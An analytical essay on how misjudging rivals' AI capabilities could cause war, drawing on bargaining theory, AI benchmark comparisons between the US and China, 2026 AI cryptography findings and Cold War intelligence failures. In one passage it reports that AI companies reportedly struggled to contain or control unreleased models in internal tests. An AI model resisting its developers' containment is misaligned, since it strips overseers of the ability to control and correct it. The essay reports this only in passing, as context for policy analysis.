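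*a* − *b* > *c* + *d*

If A puts its chance of winning a war over a province at 0.7 (*a*), B puts A's chance at 0.4 (*b*), and each side would lose the equivalent of 0.1 of the province's value by fighting, A insists on at least 60 per cent of the province and B offers at most 50. They cannot reach a deal because their estimates differ by 0.3, which is more than their combined losses of 0.2. If both had put A's chance at 0.55, they could have agreed on any split that gave A between 45 and 65 per cent.

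Suppose instead that the war would be nuclear and would do each side damage equal to 50 times the value of the province. The two estimates can differ by at most 1, so there is always a bargain that both sides prefer to nuclear war. They may still fail to agree on it, because each may hold out in the hope that the other will give way first.

Leaders are also more likely to take a step that risks nuclear war, such as a blockade, than to choose nuclear war outright. If a blockade has a one in 1,000 chance of ending in nuclear war, the expected loss from that war is 0.05 for each side, or 0.1 combined. This is again smaller than a disagreement of 0.3 about who would prevail, so both governments could prefer the confrontation to any settlement. If the chance is one in 100, the combined loss rises to 1, which exceeds the disagreement, so there is again a settlement that both would prefer.

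AI could lead governments to misjudge the damage they would suffer in a war as well as their odds of winning it. If retaliation would do 50 units of damage, a government that was 99 per cent sure its AI could find and disable every enemy missile would put the expected damage at 0.5.

### Why governments do not compare notes

Fearon argued that disagreement about who would win is not enough to explain a war, because two rational governments with the same information should reach about the same estimate. A lasting disagreement therefore requires hidden information. Sharing it would resolve the disagreement, but a weak government gains by bluffing, and a strong one may keep quiet because its rival would prepare for whatever it revealed. Fearon's example is the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Most Russian leaders expected an easy victory, while Japanese commanders thought their chances were about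 even. Japan could hardly correct the Russians without endangering its plan, which began with a surprise attack.

Secrecy about capabilities could matter more with AI than with weapons such as battleships, which a state can show to a foreign naval attaché without making them less effective. If a state proves that its AI has found a way into a rival's air-defence network, the rival can close the gap within days. The state could instead demonstrate its AI's general ability, for example by publishing a difficult mathematical proof, but the rival would learn little from this about what the AI had found in the rival's networks.

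Rendall and colleagues add that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its systems. The attacker would then know more about the victim's forces than the victim did. Fearon, by contrast, assumes that each government knows its own strength better than its rival does.

### What counting chips can show

Analysts can photograph data centres from space as easily as missile silos, and the power supply gives a rough idea of how many chips a building holds. But a trained model is a computer file that satellites can't photograph, and images of a data centre don't show whether its chips are training a new model, answering customers' questions or standing idle. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that the world's AI computing power in May was equivalent to about 20 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. The companies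 with the best models were using less than half of it, though Epoch called its estimates of their share tentative.

Outsiders have also misjudged how much computing power a leading model needs. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published in December 2026 by Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), gives company figures that AI developers normally keep secret. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were the best in the world at the time, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. The Chinese technology site 机器之心 describes the figures in detail in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish attributed much of the recent improvement to better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Both men said that people tend to overestimate the computing power behind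 Anthropic's models.

By a rough estimate, such a training run needs only a small share of the world's AI chips. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a developer might get 40 per cent of that in practice. Reaching 10²⁶ operations would then take about 29,000 chips working for 100 days, or one in every 700 of the world's total. An intelligence agency looking only for enormous data centres could miss it. However, in a discussion on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the word "most" does not rule out Anthropic's largest models having exceeded 10²⁶.

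Estimates for other companies also show that computing power and ability are only loosely related. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 3, from February 2025, took 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and that the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.1, released six months later, took about a hundredth of that. Yet they score almost the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index, at 138.7 and 138.5. An analyst who judged the two models by their training computation would have thought the American one far superior.

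Counting chips is still useful. Kaplan wrote that computing power may remain the most important resource in AI research, because companies need it to run experiments and produce training data. It also limits how many copies of a model a country can run at once. A chip count is therefore a better guide to how much AI work a country can do than to how good its best model is.

Inspectors could misjudge a rival's AI even if they had access to a company's internal measurements. Pretraining loss, for example, measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training, so lower is better. An inspector relying on loss would have ranked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 (0.876) above its o3 model (0.902). But o3 had gone through much more reinforcement learning, a later stage that teaches a model to solve problems, and it scored higher on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, with 149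 to GPT-4.5's 137.

Kaplan warned that a developer can make its loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, because customers do not pay for a low loss. He was writing about safety limits that companies might set for themselves, but a government that wanted to understate its AI capabilities could do the same.

### What benchmarks measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that evaluators give to different models. CAISI, the US government's evaluation centre, combines several benchmarks by a method that educational researchers developed for comparing students. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The model's chance of success depends only on the difference between them:

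chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A computer finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the test results. On CAISI's scale, each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of success. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 in the spring of 2026 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. On a task where DeepSeek's model had an even chance of success, GPT-5.5 would therefore succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

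This single number hides large differences between subjects. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97 per cent in one mathematics competition, against 100 per cent for GPT-5.5, but the gap was much wider in cybersecurity (32 against 71 per cent) and on a private software engineering test (44 against 78 per cent). CAISI gives its five subject areas equal weight, which is a sensible default, but a general planning a cyberattack would care far more about cybersecurity than about the other four.

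AI's abilities are also uneven compared with people's. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that AI agents completed about 66 per cent of a set of ordinary computer tasks in 2025, while robots succeeded at only 12 per cent of real household tasks. Robots reached 89 per cent on one test in simulation, so a laboratory demonstration may be a poor guide to how a machine will perform outside the laboratory.

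Results also depend on how much computing power evaluators let a model use for reasoning. Pruet and colleagues note that many tasks a model can't do with little computing power become possible with more. A model may fail a test only because the evaluators gave it too little. A state could therefore underestimate a rival that is willing to use a thousand times as much on one important problem.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises the more basic objection that no measure of AI has equal steps. A rise of one degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the thermometer, but a gap of 3 or 6 per cent between two models may be trivial or enormous. Measuring the gap in months avoids part of the problem, because rescaling the scores does not change the date on which the leader reached a given level. It does not help states decide which abilities to include in the measure.

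Even a perfect measure of a rival's AI models would not show how its armed forces use them. If Danzig is right that military value depends mainly on how well armed forces assimilate AI, a country eight months behind could get more from its models than a leading country whose officers do not use theirs. Foreign observers can follow some of this assimilation through contracts, exercises and training courses, but they will find it harder to tell whether officers have learned when to ignore the software.

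### How far behind is China?

The best-known estimates of the gap between the United States and China range from two to fourteen months, mostly because they compare different things.

| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best American and Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the best American models, April 2026 | About 8 months |
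| DeepSeek's own results, as CAISI reads them | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the best American models, April 2026 | About 2 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |

Epoch's seven-month figure is a historical average, and its data appear to end in December 2025. The four-month figure is more recent, but it measures open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, rather than countries. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, but if a Chinese company kept a better model closed, this comparison would not count it as Chinese progress.

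CAISI and DeepSeek disagree because they used different tests. DeepSeek chose the benchmarks in its own technical report, while CAISI committed to a set before seeing the results and included some whose questions are not public. Developers can tune a model to public questions, or the questions can get into its training data by accident. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were 8 to 10 months behind on private benchmarks but only 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. This gap is a good reason to prefer CAISI's figure, but CAISI works for one of the two rivals, and both would find a neutral body with its own private tests more convincing.

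The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and published its results on 35 benchmarks. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counted 19 on which it beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 12 on which it beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. A week after the release, the British and American government evaluators, UK AISI and CAISI, published results that were much less favorable to Kimi K3. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, while the best American models completed 28.5. In 41 attempts to exploit known flaws in browser software, it never gained full control of the target program, while the best models averaged 20 successes. But it completed the whole network attack once in ten tries, so a state could still do harm with it. The evaluators called the results preliminary, and their overall cyber score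 for Kimi K3 rests on a single benchmark.

The estimates also change quickly. Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate of China's gap with the US fell from 9 per cent in May 2026 to 6 per cent in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. By late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) was discussing a possible gap of up to nine months. An official who read only one of these reports could reasonably conclude that China was catching up or falling back, depending on which one they read.

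Observers also disagree about why China is so close to the United States in AI. A joint report by US congressional committees, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Developers can extract capabilities by distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic argues similarly, and believes the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping distillation and closing loopholes in its export controls. Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies, so it has an interest in this conclusion. The explanation matters for forecasts because a country that depends on copying may stay close to the leader without being able to overtake it.

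Faster progress would also make a constant time lag matter more. If time horizons keep doubling every four months, the AI of a country four months behind can handle tasks half as long as the leader's can. A lag of eight months reduces that to a quarter, and a lag of fourteen months to less than a tenth.

### Models that outsiders cannot test

All these comparisons use models that companies have released. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones and had struggled to contain or control them in internal tests. It also reported that employees were debating whether to release future models at all.

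Kaplan's article, published ten days later, quantified Anthropic's share of this hidden progress. Anthropic's best public model, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4 on the company's version of the capabilities index. Unreleased models from August, September and November scored 175.8, 181.8 and 186.3, an average rise of 3.5 points a month. At that pace, the newest model's 6.9-point lead over Fable 5.2 represents about two months of progress. If Chinese companies held back nothing similar, the true American lead would be about two months longer than the public one. No comparable figures exist for Chinese laboratories.

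Two months is less alarming than "far more powerful" might suggest, but Chinese officials who read the Axios report had no way to work this out. They also had reason to doubt both accounts, because companies that need investors benefit from appearing to be ahead. If companies stopped releasing their best models, the hidden part of the lead could grow every month without changing the public rankings.

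The US government may not know how capable American AI is either, because much of the information about it belongs to private companies. A president could go into a crisis with a poor idea of what a laboratory in San Francisco had built, and a rival could mistake the resulting confusion for a bluff.

### The cryptography discoveries of 2026

Governments use cryptography to keep their messages secret and to prove that an order is genuine. If one state could secretly break another's codes, it could read the other's military plans or perhaps forge its orders. During 2026, AI models began to find weaknesses in cryptographic systems, and the companies that owned the models learned of those weaknesses first.

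In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described how one researcher and a Claude model had found an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method meant to resist quantum computers. The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. Finding it took 60 hours and cost about $100,000, although experts had already studied HAWK for two years. Nobody was using HAWK yet, and its designers withdrew it the day after publication.

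On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, the family of methods behind the new American standards for resisting quantum computers. One paper contained a much faster quantum attack on certain lattice problems, and the other three supported the security of some lattice systems. A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* that the attack did not break the American standards, but the panel expected others to improve the attack. Foreign governments could check the proofs without trusting Anthropic or the panel, because the company had written them in a form that a computer can verify.

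The companies had also found weaknesses in current cryptography that they did not publish. According to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*, these findings led American officials to urge a faster change to new systems, though they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency, which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies announced no pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

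Chinese officials could therefore learn that the weaknesses existed, but not which systems they affected or how long an attack would take. One of China's national encryption standards uses elliptic curves, as many Western systems do, but officials would have to guess whether an American discovery applied to their own codes. They could not safely rely on American reassurances, because the United States would have strong reason to give such reassurances if it could read Chinese messages.

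Misjudging a rival's AI could be dangerous in either direction. Suppose AI let the United States read Chinese military communications, but China did not believe it. American leaders would raise their estimate of America's chances in a war and Chinese leaders would not, so the gap between the two estimates would grow. If the United States could not read those communications but China feared that it could, Chinese leaders might make unnecessary concessions. They might also give local commanders more authority to fire, because they no longer trusted their links to those commanders.

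No public evidence shows that any government has used the discoveries against another. The United States also depends on widely used cryptography, so it has a strong reason to repair the weaknesses, and repairs on that scale are hard to make without revealing roughly where the problem was. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued in December that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Such a secret might give its holder an advantage for months rather than decades, but a crisis can begin and end in that time.

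### How secrets get out

Open-weight models are the easiest to study. Evaluators can count a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that make it up, and run tests without the developer's permission. CAISI (2026) concluded that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was probably the best open-weight model when it came out, although it was behind the best American models.

The American government can measure China's AI more easily than China can measure America's, because it can download the leading Chinese models. It compared the Chinese model Kimi K3 with American models with the American models' safeguards switched off. Chinese evaluators have to use public versions of American models, which may refuse dangerous requests, so they may underestimate what the American government can do with the same models. Open-weight models also limit how far a country with enough chips can fall behind,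 because its government can run the best of them.

Spies could in principle get a rival's test results and the model itself, and some analysts cited by Rendall and colleagues think espionage would make any lead short-lived. But successful theft can make the two sides' estimates diverge. Suppose A has a secret model, and both governments put its chance of winning a war at 0.7. B then steals a copy without A noticing and lowers its estimate of A's chance to 0.45, while A's estimate stays at 0.7. If war would cost each side 0.1, the theft has left no bargain that both would accept, because B cannot explain its new confidence without revealing what its spies have done.

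Researchers who change employers also take with them knowledge of which methods worked and which failed, and this can save the new employer months of experiments. Yao Shunyu, for example, left OpenAI and became chief AI scientist at the Chinese company Tencent in 2025. But such knowledge goes out of date quickly because companies replace their best models every few months.

Published research goes out of date, and companies choose what to publish. Kaplan released Anthropic's loss figures because OpenAI had released its own two weeks earlier, so one company's disclosure can encourage another's. Neither company published the training methods behind its figures. If a rival government believes such figures, it can use them to correct its estimate of American AI without learning how to build the systems.

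### When uncertainty makes leaders cautious

A bargain is at risk when two governments are each confident in a different estimate of state A's chance of winning. Uncertainty alone does not prevent a bargain. If both governments think the chance could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7 but take 0.5 as their best guess, their estimates do not differ.

Doubt can even make a bargain possible when the two sides' best guesses would rule one out. In the earlier case, A puts its chance of winning at 0.7 and B puts its own at 0.6, which leaves no deal that both would accept. If both governments distrust their figures and plan on a chance 0.2 lower, A will accept 40 per cent of the province and B will insist on only 30. Any split that gives A between 40 and 70 per cent, with the rest going to B, is then acceptable to both.

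A state considering a nuclear first strike has particular reason to be careful. Suppose its rival has 100 missiles, and its AI analysts cannot tell whether each has a 0.1 per cent or a 5 per cent chance of surviving the strike. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one missile survives is about 10 per cent in the first case and more than 99 per cent in the second. The attacker cannot rehearse against the rival's real forces, and running more simulations may not reveal which case is true. A leader would need extraordinary confidence in the AI to order an attack under this uncertainty.

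Uncertainty about whether an attacker's AI has found all of a defender's missiles restrains the attacker. But it can frighten the defender's leaders, who may worry about even a small chance that the AI has succeeded, unless they are confident of their second-strike capability. Rendall and colleagues point out that such fears, even if unjustified, could make a state quick to fire in a crisis.

Leaders also cannot take uncertainty into account if they never hear about it. By the time an estimate reaches a president, a lead of 4 to 14 months may have become "about seven months ahead", with no mention of unreleased models or of how much the estimate depends on the tests used. Intelligence agencies could report the full range and the reasons for it, and ask a separate team to argue for each end. These precautions would be easy to take, though they would not help much with a leader who wanted a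 reason to act.

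## How Cold War rivals misjudged each other's technology

During the Cold War, both superpowers seriously misjudged weapons they could not observe well. In the late 1950s, American officials feared Soviet bombers and missiles that mostly did not exist. In the early 1980s, Soviet officials feared an American surprise attack, although no evidence has emerged that the United States was planning one.

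### The bomber gap

In July 1955 the Soviet air force displayed its new long-range bomber, which NATO called the Bison, at an air show near Moscow. Foreign observers counted ten Bisons and then eighteen more, but the first ten had probably circled out of sight and come back with eight others. American analysts then estimated how many bombers Soviet factories could build at full capacity, and in 1956 they projected that the Soviet Union would have about 800 heavy bombers by 1960. It had fewer than 200 that year. After the projection, U.S. Air Force officers and their supporters in Congress warned of a "bomber gap" and won money for more American bombers.

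The U-2, an American spy plane that flew higher than Soviet fighters could reach, provided the first correction. In July 1956 U-2s photographed nine bomber bases in the western Soviet Union, and analysts found no Bison bombers at any of them. President Eisenhower could not use the pictures in public without admitting that American aircraft were violating Soviet airspace.

### Sputnik and the missile gap

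In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the R-7, the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). On 4 October another R-7 put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. The launch proved that Soviet engineers had a rocket powerful enough to reach the United States, but not that a warhead would survive re-entry and land near its target, or that factories could produce the rocket in quantity. In the August test the dummy warhead had broken up on its way down. Crews also needed many hours to prepare an R-7 for launch, and its enormous pad was hard to hide.

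Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American analysts had photographs of only a small part of the country, so they could not disprove his claim. They often filled gaps by assuming that Soviet engineers worked the way American engineers did. In a *National Intelligence Estimate* published by the State Department, they acknowledged relying considerably on "US analogy" when assessing missile accuracy.

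American politics also pushed the estimates up. The air force, which wanted more missiles of its own, favoured the highest estimates, and John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* explains that the gap was between the missiles the United States had already planned and those the Soviet Union might build. Estimates of how many Soviet ICBMs would be ready around mid-1961 fell as the evidence improved.

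| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBMs or launchers around mid-1961 |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 500 |
| February 1960 | 140–200 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 |
| Later evidence | About 4 to 6 |

U-2s flew over the Soviet Union only about two dozen times before a Soviet missile shot one down in May 1960. That August the first successful Corona satellite dropped a capsule of film covering more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together. According to the military writer John D. Gresham, the U-2 improved the estimates somewhat, and Corona and other sources made them good enough to base policy on.

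By September 1961 analysts had good coverage of more than half the areas where Soviet ICBMs were most likely to be. According to their estimate, published as the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, they had learned what to look for from launch pads at the Soviet test ranges. Many suspected sites turned out to have no missiles, but the analysts also found two complexes they had not suspected. They concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of the cumbersome first missiles and wait for a better one.

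The photographs did not persuade the air force's intelligence chief, who put the Soviet force at about 50 launchers and predicted 250 by mid-1963. The other agencies predicted 75 to 125 by that date. He made the same mistake that people had made about Sputnik, arguing that a missile with such a good test record must already be in service in substantial numbers.

### From the missile gap to Cuba

Eisenhower's government responded to Sputnik by offering medium-range missiles to its European allies. Fifteen of them went to Turkey and stayed there until Kennedy traded them away in the Cuban missile crisis. Kennedy had also sped up American missile programmes, and by 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles on land and 656 Polaris missiles on submarines. The false estimates cannot explain the whole build-up, because Kennedy's officials decided on much of it after learning that their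 country was ahead. But McNamara, his defence secretary, said in 1967 that the United States would have built fewer weapons if it had known more about Soviet plans.

In October 1961 McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, announced that after a surprise attack the United States could hit back at least as hard as the Soviet Union could strike first. That ended Khrushchev's bluff. He had very few ICBMs. According to the September estimate, he also had 250 to 300 launchers for missiles with ranges of 700 and 1,100 nautical miles, which could hit Europe from Soviet territory but not the main American cities. In 1962 he began sending 1,100-mile missiles to Cuba, where he planned 40 launchers, some for a longer-range missile, when he had only a few dozen ICBMs at home.

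Many historians think Khrushchev was trying to repair the imbalance that Gilpatric had exposed. Khrushchev stressed the defence of Cuba, a reasonable concern after the American-backed invasion of 1961, and he may well have wanted both. Better intelligence calmed American leaders, but if the imbalance did influence Khrushchev, they gave a weaker rival a reason to take risks by announcing what they knew.

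### The RYAN programme

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, head of the KGB, the Soviet security service, told his officers that, above all, they must not miss American preparations for a nuclear strike. The KGB called the resulting programme RYAN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". According to the National Security Archive (2018), in February 1983 the KGB sent its stations abroad a list of 20 tasks, which included reporting on the stocks in blood banks, the activities of church leaders and the places where governments would shelter in a war. Historian Simon Miles's *The War Scare That Wasn’t* (2020) describes other proposed warning signs, including unusually full car parks at government offices, museums packing away their exhibits and the mass slaughter of livestock.

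Signs of preparation for an attack were easy to misread. In late October 1983, Soviet intelligence noticed tighter security at American bases and more coded messages between Washington and London. The bases had tightened security after a bomb killed American marines in Beirut, and the messages concerned the American invasion of Grenada, a former British colony.

RYAN also had a computer model. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (1990), a White House advisory group, described it in *The Soviet "War Scare"*, a review that remained secret until 2015. KGB analysts weighted about 40,000 pieces of military, political and economic data and combined them into one figure for Soviet power, with American power fixed at 100. They thought the Soviet Union would be safe at 60, preferably 70, and dangerously inferior below 40. By 1984 the figure was 45. The board repeated a claim that the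 Soviet Union would attack within weeks of falling below 40, but found no evidence that the Politburo, the top Soviet leadership, had based any plans on the model.

The analysts assumed that the United States might launch a surprise attack if it ever gained decisive superiority, so their model counted Soviet economic decline relative to the United States as a warning of war. Suppose, with invented growth rates, that American power grew by 3 per cent a year and Soviet power by 1 per cent. Soviet power would fall from 45 to 40 per cent of American power in six years, even if the United States made no preparations to attack. More data on steel output or missile numbers could change that percentage but could not show whether the assumption was right.

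### New missiles and missile defence

American weapons gave Soviet leaders reason to worry. In January 1983 Andropov, then the Soviet leader, told a West German politician that the new Pershing II missiles could reach Soviet territory in about six minutes, compared with 30 for missiles fired from the United States. The advisory board put the Pershing's range at 1,800 kilometres, enough to threaten Soviet forces further west but not to reach Moscow from West Germany. Warsaw Pact sources wrongly believed the range was 2,500 kilometres, which would have put Moscow, and the leaders who had to order retaliation, within reach. Those leaders would have had only about eight minutes' warning, less than before they began an expensive programme of new radars and satellites.

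The board also estimated how the balance looked to Soviet planners. After a surprise attack, their forces could deliver only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads they needed for their wartime objectives. The Soviet Union was therefore poorly placed to win a nuclear war, but it could still deter one, because the remaining 1,500 or so warheads were enough to destroy the United States as a functioning country.

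In March 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on shooting down ballistic missiles. According to Miles, Warsaw Pact leaders feared that accurate new American missiles would destroy most Soviet missiles on the ground and SDI would then stop the rest. Even a limited defence could help an attacker. A system able to stop 200 warheads would barely matter against 5,000, but it could stop every one if a first strike had left the Soviet Union with only 200.

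Reagan wrote in his diary that the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) might take twenty years or more, but Soviet leaders treated it as urgent. At Reykjavik in 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev refused to agree to deep cuts in nuclear weapons unless the United States confined SDI research to the laboratory. Soviet scientists had advised that decoys and extra missiles could defeat such a defence at much lower cost, and in 1987 Gorbachev stopped demanding limits on SDI as a condition for a treaty on medium-range missiles. The United States never built the shield Reagan had described.

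### Able Archer

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO held Able Archer, its annual rehearsal of the procedures for using nuclear weapons. Relations with the Soviet Union were already bad. That spring, American navy aircraft had made a mock bombing run over a Soviet-held island in the Pacific, and on 1 September a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board. Unlike earlier versions, the 1983 exercise used new message formats and simulated each stage of alert. Some American crews also taxied aircraft carrying realistic dummy warheads.

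Soviet commanders put air units in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert. Leonard Perroots, intelligence chief for the US Air Force in Europe, advised against raising American readiness in response. In a 1989 memorandum, he reported that the Soviet alert had included "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". The State Department published the memorandum in 2021 and later deleted it from its official history, according to the National Security Archive (2025).

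In 1984 American intelligence agencies concluded that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent war and that their warnings of it were propaganda. The advisory board thought the agencies had been far too confident. Andropov had given his warnings to the KGB in secret, so he was not trying to influence Western voters. The Soviet Union had also made real sacrifices, such as withdrawing the army transport that normally helped with the harvest. A later CIA study (1997) agreed that the warnings were closer to genuine fear than to disinformation. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) describes a 1995 study which found that American analysts had underestimated Soviet fear of a first strike over a much longer period.

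Miles argues that historians have greatly exaggerated the danger, and that much of their evidence comes from one man, Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain. East German and Czechoslovak records show that Warsaw Pact officers knew Able Archer's script beforehand and regarded it as an exercise. The Politburo had held an emergency meeting about the Korean airliner, but its two meetings after Able Archer dealt mainly with domestic matters. Soviet forces ended their alert on 9 November, just as the exercise reached simulated nuclear use, when a disguised attack would have been most likely.

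Miles also disputes the importance of RYAN. According to the advisory board, the computer model had been running since 1979 and the Politburo received its results every month. But in October 1983 the KGB's head of foreign intelligence told East German colleagues that the central decisions about RYAN had not yet been made, and its officials did not settle the final list of 292 indicators until 1986. Miles's evidence is better because it comes from officials discussing the project at the time.

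These records make it very unlikely that Soviet leaders were about to launch a nuclear attack, but they do not rule out that some people were afraid. Former officials had reasons to deny having panicked, and most KGB files remain closed. Miles also wrote before the State Department published Perroots's memorandum, although the alert it describes in one air army does not show what the Politburo believed. Andropov may have feared something less immediate than a surprise attack. In July 1981 he told the East German security chief that the United States wanted enough superiority to put the Soviet Union in "checkmate" without starting a war.

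The advisory board proposed that analysts handle this kind of doubt by estimating how likely each explanation is and how much harm would follow from wrongly rejecting it. Suppose they think there is an 80 per cent chance that a rival is only pretending to be afraid, that ignoring real fear would do 100 units of harm, and that responding to pretended fear would do 5. Ignoring the fear then has an expected harm of 20 and responding has an expected harm of 4, so the government should make its exercises less alarming even though it thinks the fear is probably fake.

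### Why photographs helped more than warning signs

American analysts were trying to count Soviet launchers, so a photograph of an empty field was evidence against a high estimate. KGB officers were looking for an intention to attack, and if they found no sign of one, their superiors could conclude that the Americans had hidden it. Gordievsky said that KGB stations had to report alarming information even when their officers did not believe it.

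A numerical example shows how much this reporting rule could distort an analyst's estimate of the odds of an attack. Suppose the KGB watches 50 independent signs, each of which appears in 20 per cent of normal months and 25 per cent of months before an attack. Seeing a sign should multiply the estimated odds by 1.25, and not seeing it should multiply them by about 0.94. In a normal month, about ten signs would appear. If officers reported only those ten, the analyst's estimate would rise about ninefold. If they also reported that the other 40 were absent, it would end up about 30 per cent lower than it started.

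The United States also had biased reporting, such as the air force's missile estimates. But its intelligence agencies disagreed openly in the same document, and the president could compare their arguments with the photographs. Markus Wolf, who ran East German foreign intelligence, called RYAN a "burdensome waste of time", but his service kept collecting intelligence for it.

### What carries over to AI

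A spectacular AI result can mislead a rival, as Sputnik did, because the result does not show that an army can use the model in a war. Companies seeking investment and armed forces seeking funding have reasons to encourage this mistake, as Khrushchev and the American air force did. The reaction to SDI suggests that rivals may also respond to an announced AI programme long before anyone knows whether it will work.

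RYAN's flaw could reappear in intelligence software if developers assumed that a rival would attack once it had a large enough lead in AI. A modern AI system built on that assumption would treat every advance in the rival's laboratories as a step towards war, even if it could sort through far more than 40,000 pieces of data and was told to count missing signs as well as alarming ones.

A mistaken estimate of a rival's AI would be harder to correct than the belief in a missile gap was, because satellites cannot photograph trained models. AI capabilities can also change faster. In 1961, American analysts expected a new missile site to take at least 18 months to build, and they believed they would detect any large construction programme. A country with enough chips can copy a new model into its existing data centres within days, so even an accurate estimate of its AI could soon be out of date.

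## When the fear of being overtaken leads to war

Satellite photographs calmed American leaders in 1961 because they showed that the Soviet Union had very few missiles. Accurate information is less comforting when it confirms that a rival will soon be much stronger. A government in that position may consider a preventive war, even if the rival has no plans to attack it.

### A promise the rising state would not keep

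Suppose a rising state and a declining state must divide a prize worth 1, such as a year's revenue from a disputed province, now and again later. Each time, the rising state proposes a division, and the declining state accepts it or goes to war. Whoever wins a war keeps everything from then on. The rising state would win with probability *p*₁ now and *p*₂ later. Both states value the later prize at only *d* times the present one, and war costs the declining state *c*.

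If the declining state waits and fights later, it can expect 1 − *p*₂ − *c*. The rising state will therefore offer it exactly that much later and no more. To keep the peace until then, the rising state can give up the whole of the present prize, but it has nothing else to give. The most the declining state can get from peace is

1 + *d*(1 − *p*₂ − *c*)

If it fights now, it has a chance of 1 − *p*₁ of winning both prizes, so it can expect

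(1 − *p*₁)(1 + *d*) − *c*

It fights now if war is worth more than the best possible peace, which simplifies to

*d*(*p*₂ − *p*₁) > *p*₁ + (1 − *d*)*c*

The left side is the present value of the bargaining strength that the declining state is about to lose. On the right, *p*₁ is the most the rising state can add to what the declining state would expect to get by fighting over the present prize. The rest of the right side is what the declining state saves by facing the cost of war later rather than now.

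If *d* is 0.9, *p*₁ is 0.3 and *c* is 0.1, the right side is 0.31. If the rising state's chance of victory will grow to 0.5, the left side is 0.18 and there is no war. If it will grow to 0.8, the left side is 0.45 and the declining state attacks.

Fighting now is worth 1.23 to the declining state in both cases. When *p*₂ is 0.5, the declining state can count on 0.4 of the later prize, worth 0.36 today, so the rising state can satisfy it with 0.87 of the present prize. When *p*₂ is 0.8, the declining state can count on only 0.1 of the later prize, worth 0.09 today. It would then need 1.14 now, which is more than the rising state can offer because the whole present prize is worth only 1.

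The rising state would also like to avoid this war, from which it would get at most 0.57. If it gave up the present prize and promised the declining state 26 per cent of the later one, the declining state would have no reason to fight, and the rising state would still get about 0.67. But once it was strong, the rising state could insist on 90 per cent of the later prize, and the declining state would have to agree. Both governments can see this in advance, so the declining state can't rely on the promise, which is known as the commitment problem.

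The two states agree about who would win, so better intelligence would not prevent the war. Fearon also stressed that the declining state may fight because it fears the peace it will later have to accept, even if it does not expect an attack. His example was Iraq's seizure of Kuwait in 1990. Even if Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have had great bargaining power over the United States, which relied on oil.

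A rising state can sometimes escape the problem by giving up part of its new strength. In earlier centuries, European powers that gained territory were expected to let their rivals gain some too. But concessions by the weaker side can make things worse if they hand over something of military value. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands near Leningrad, largely because it believed that Stalin would use them to press for more, and the Soviet Union then invaded.

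### Why speed matters

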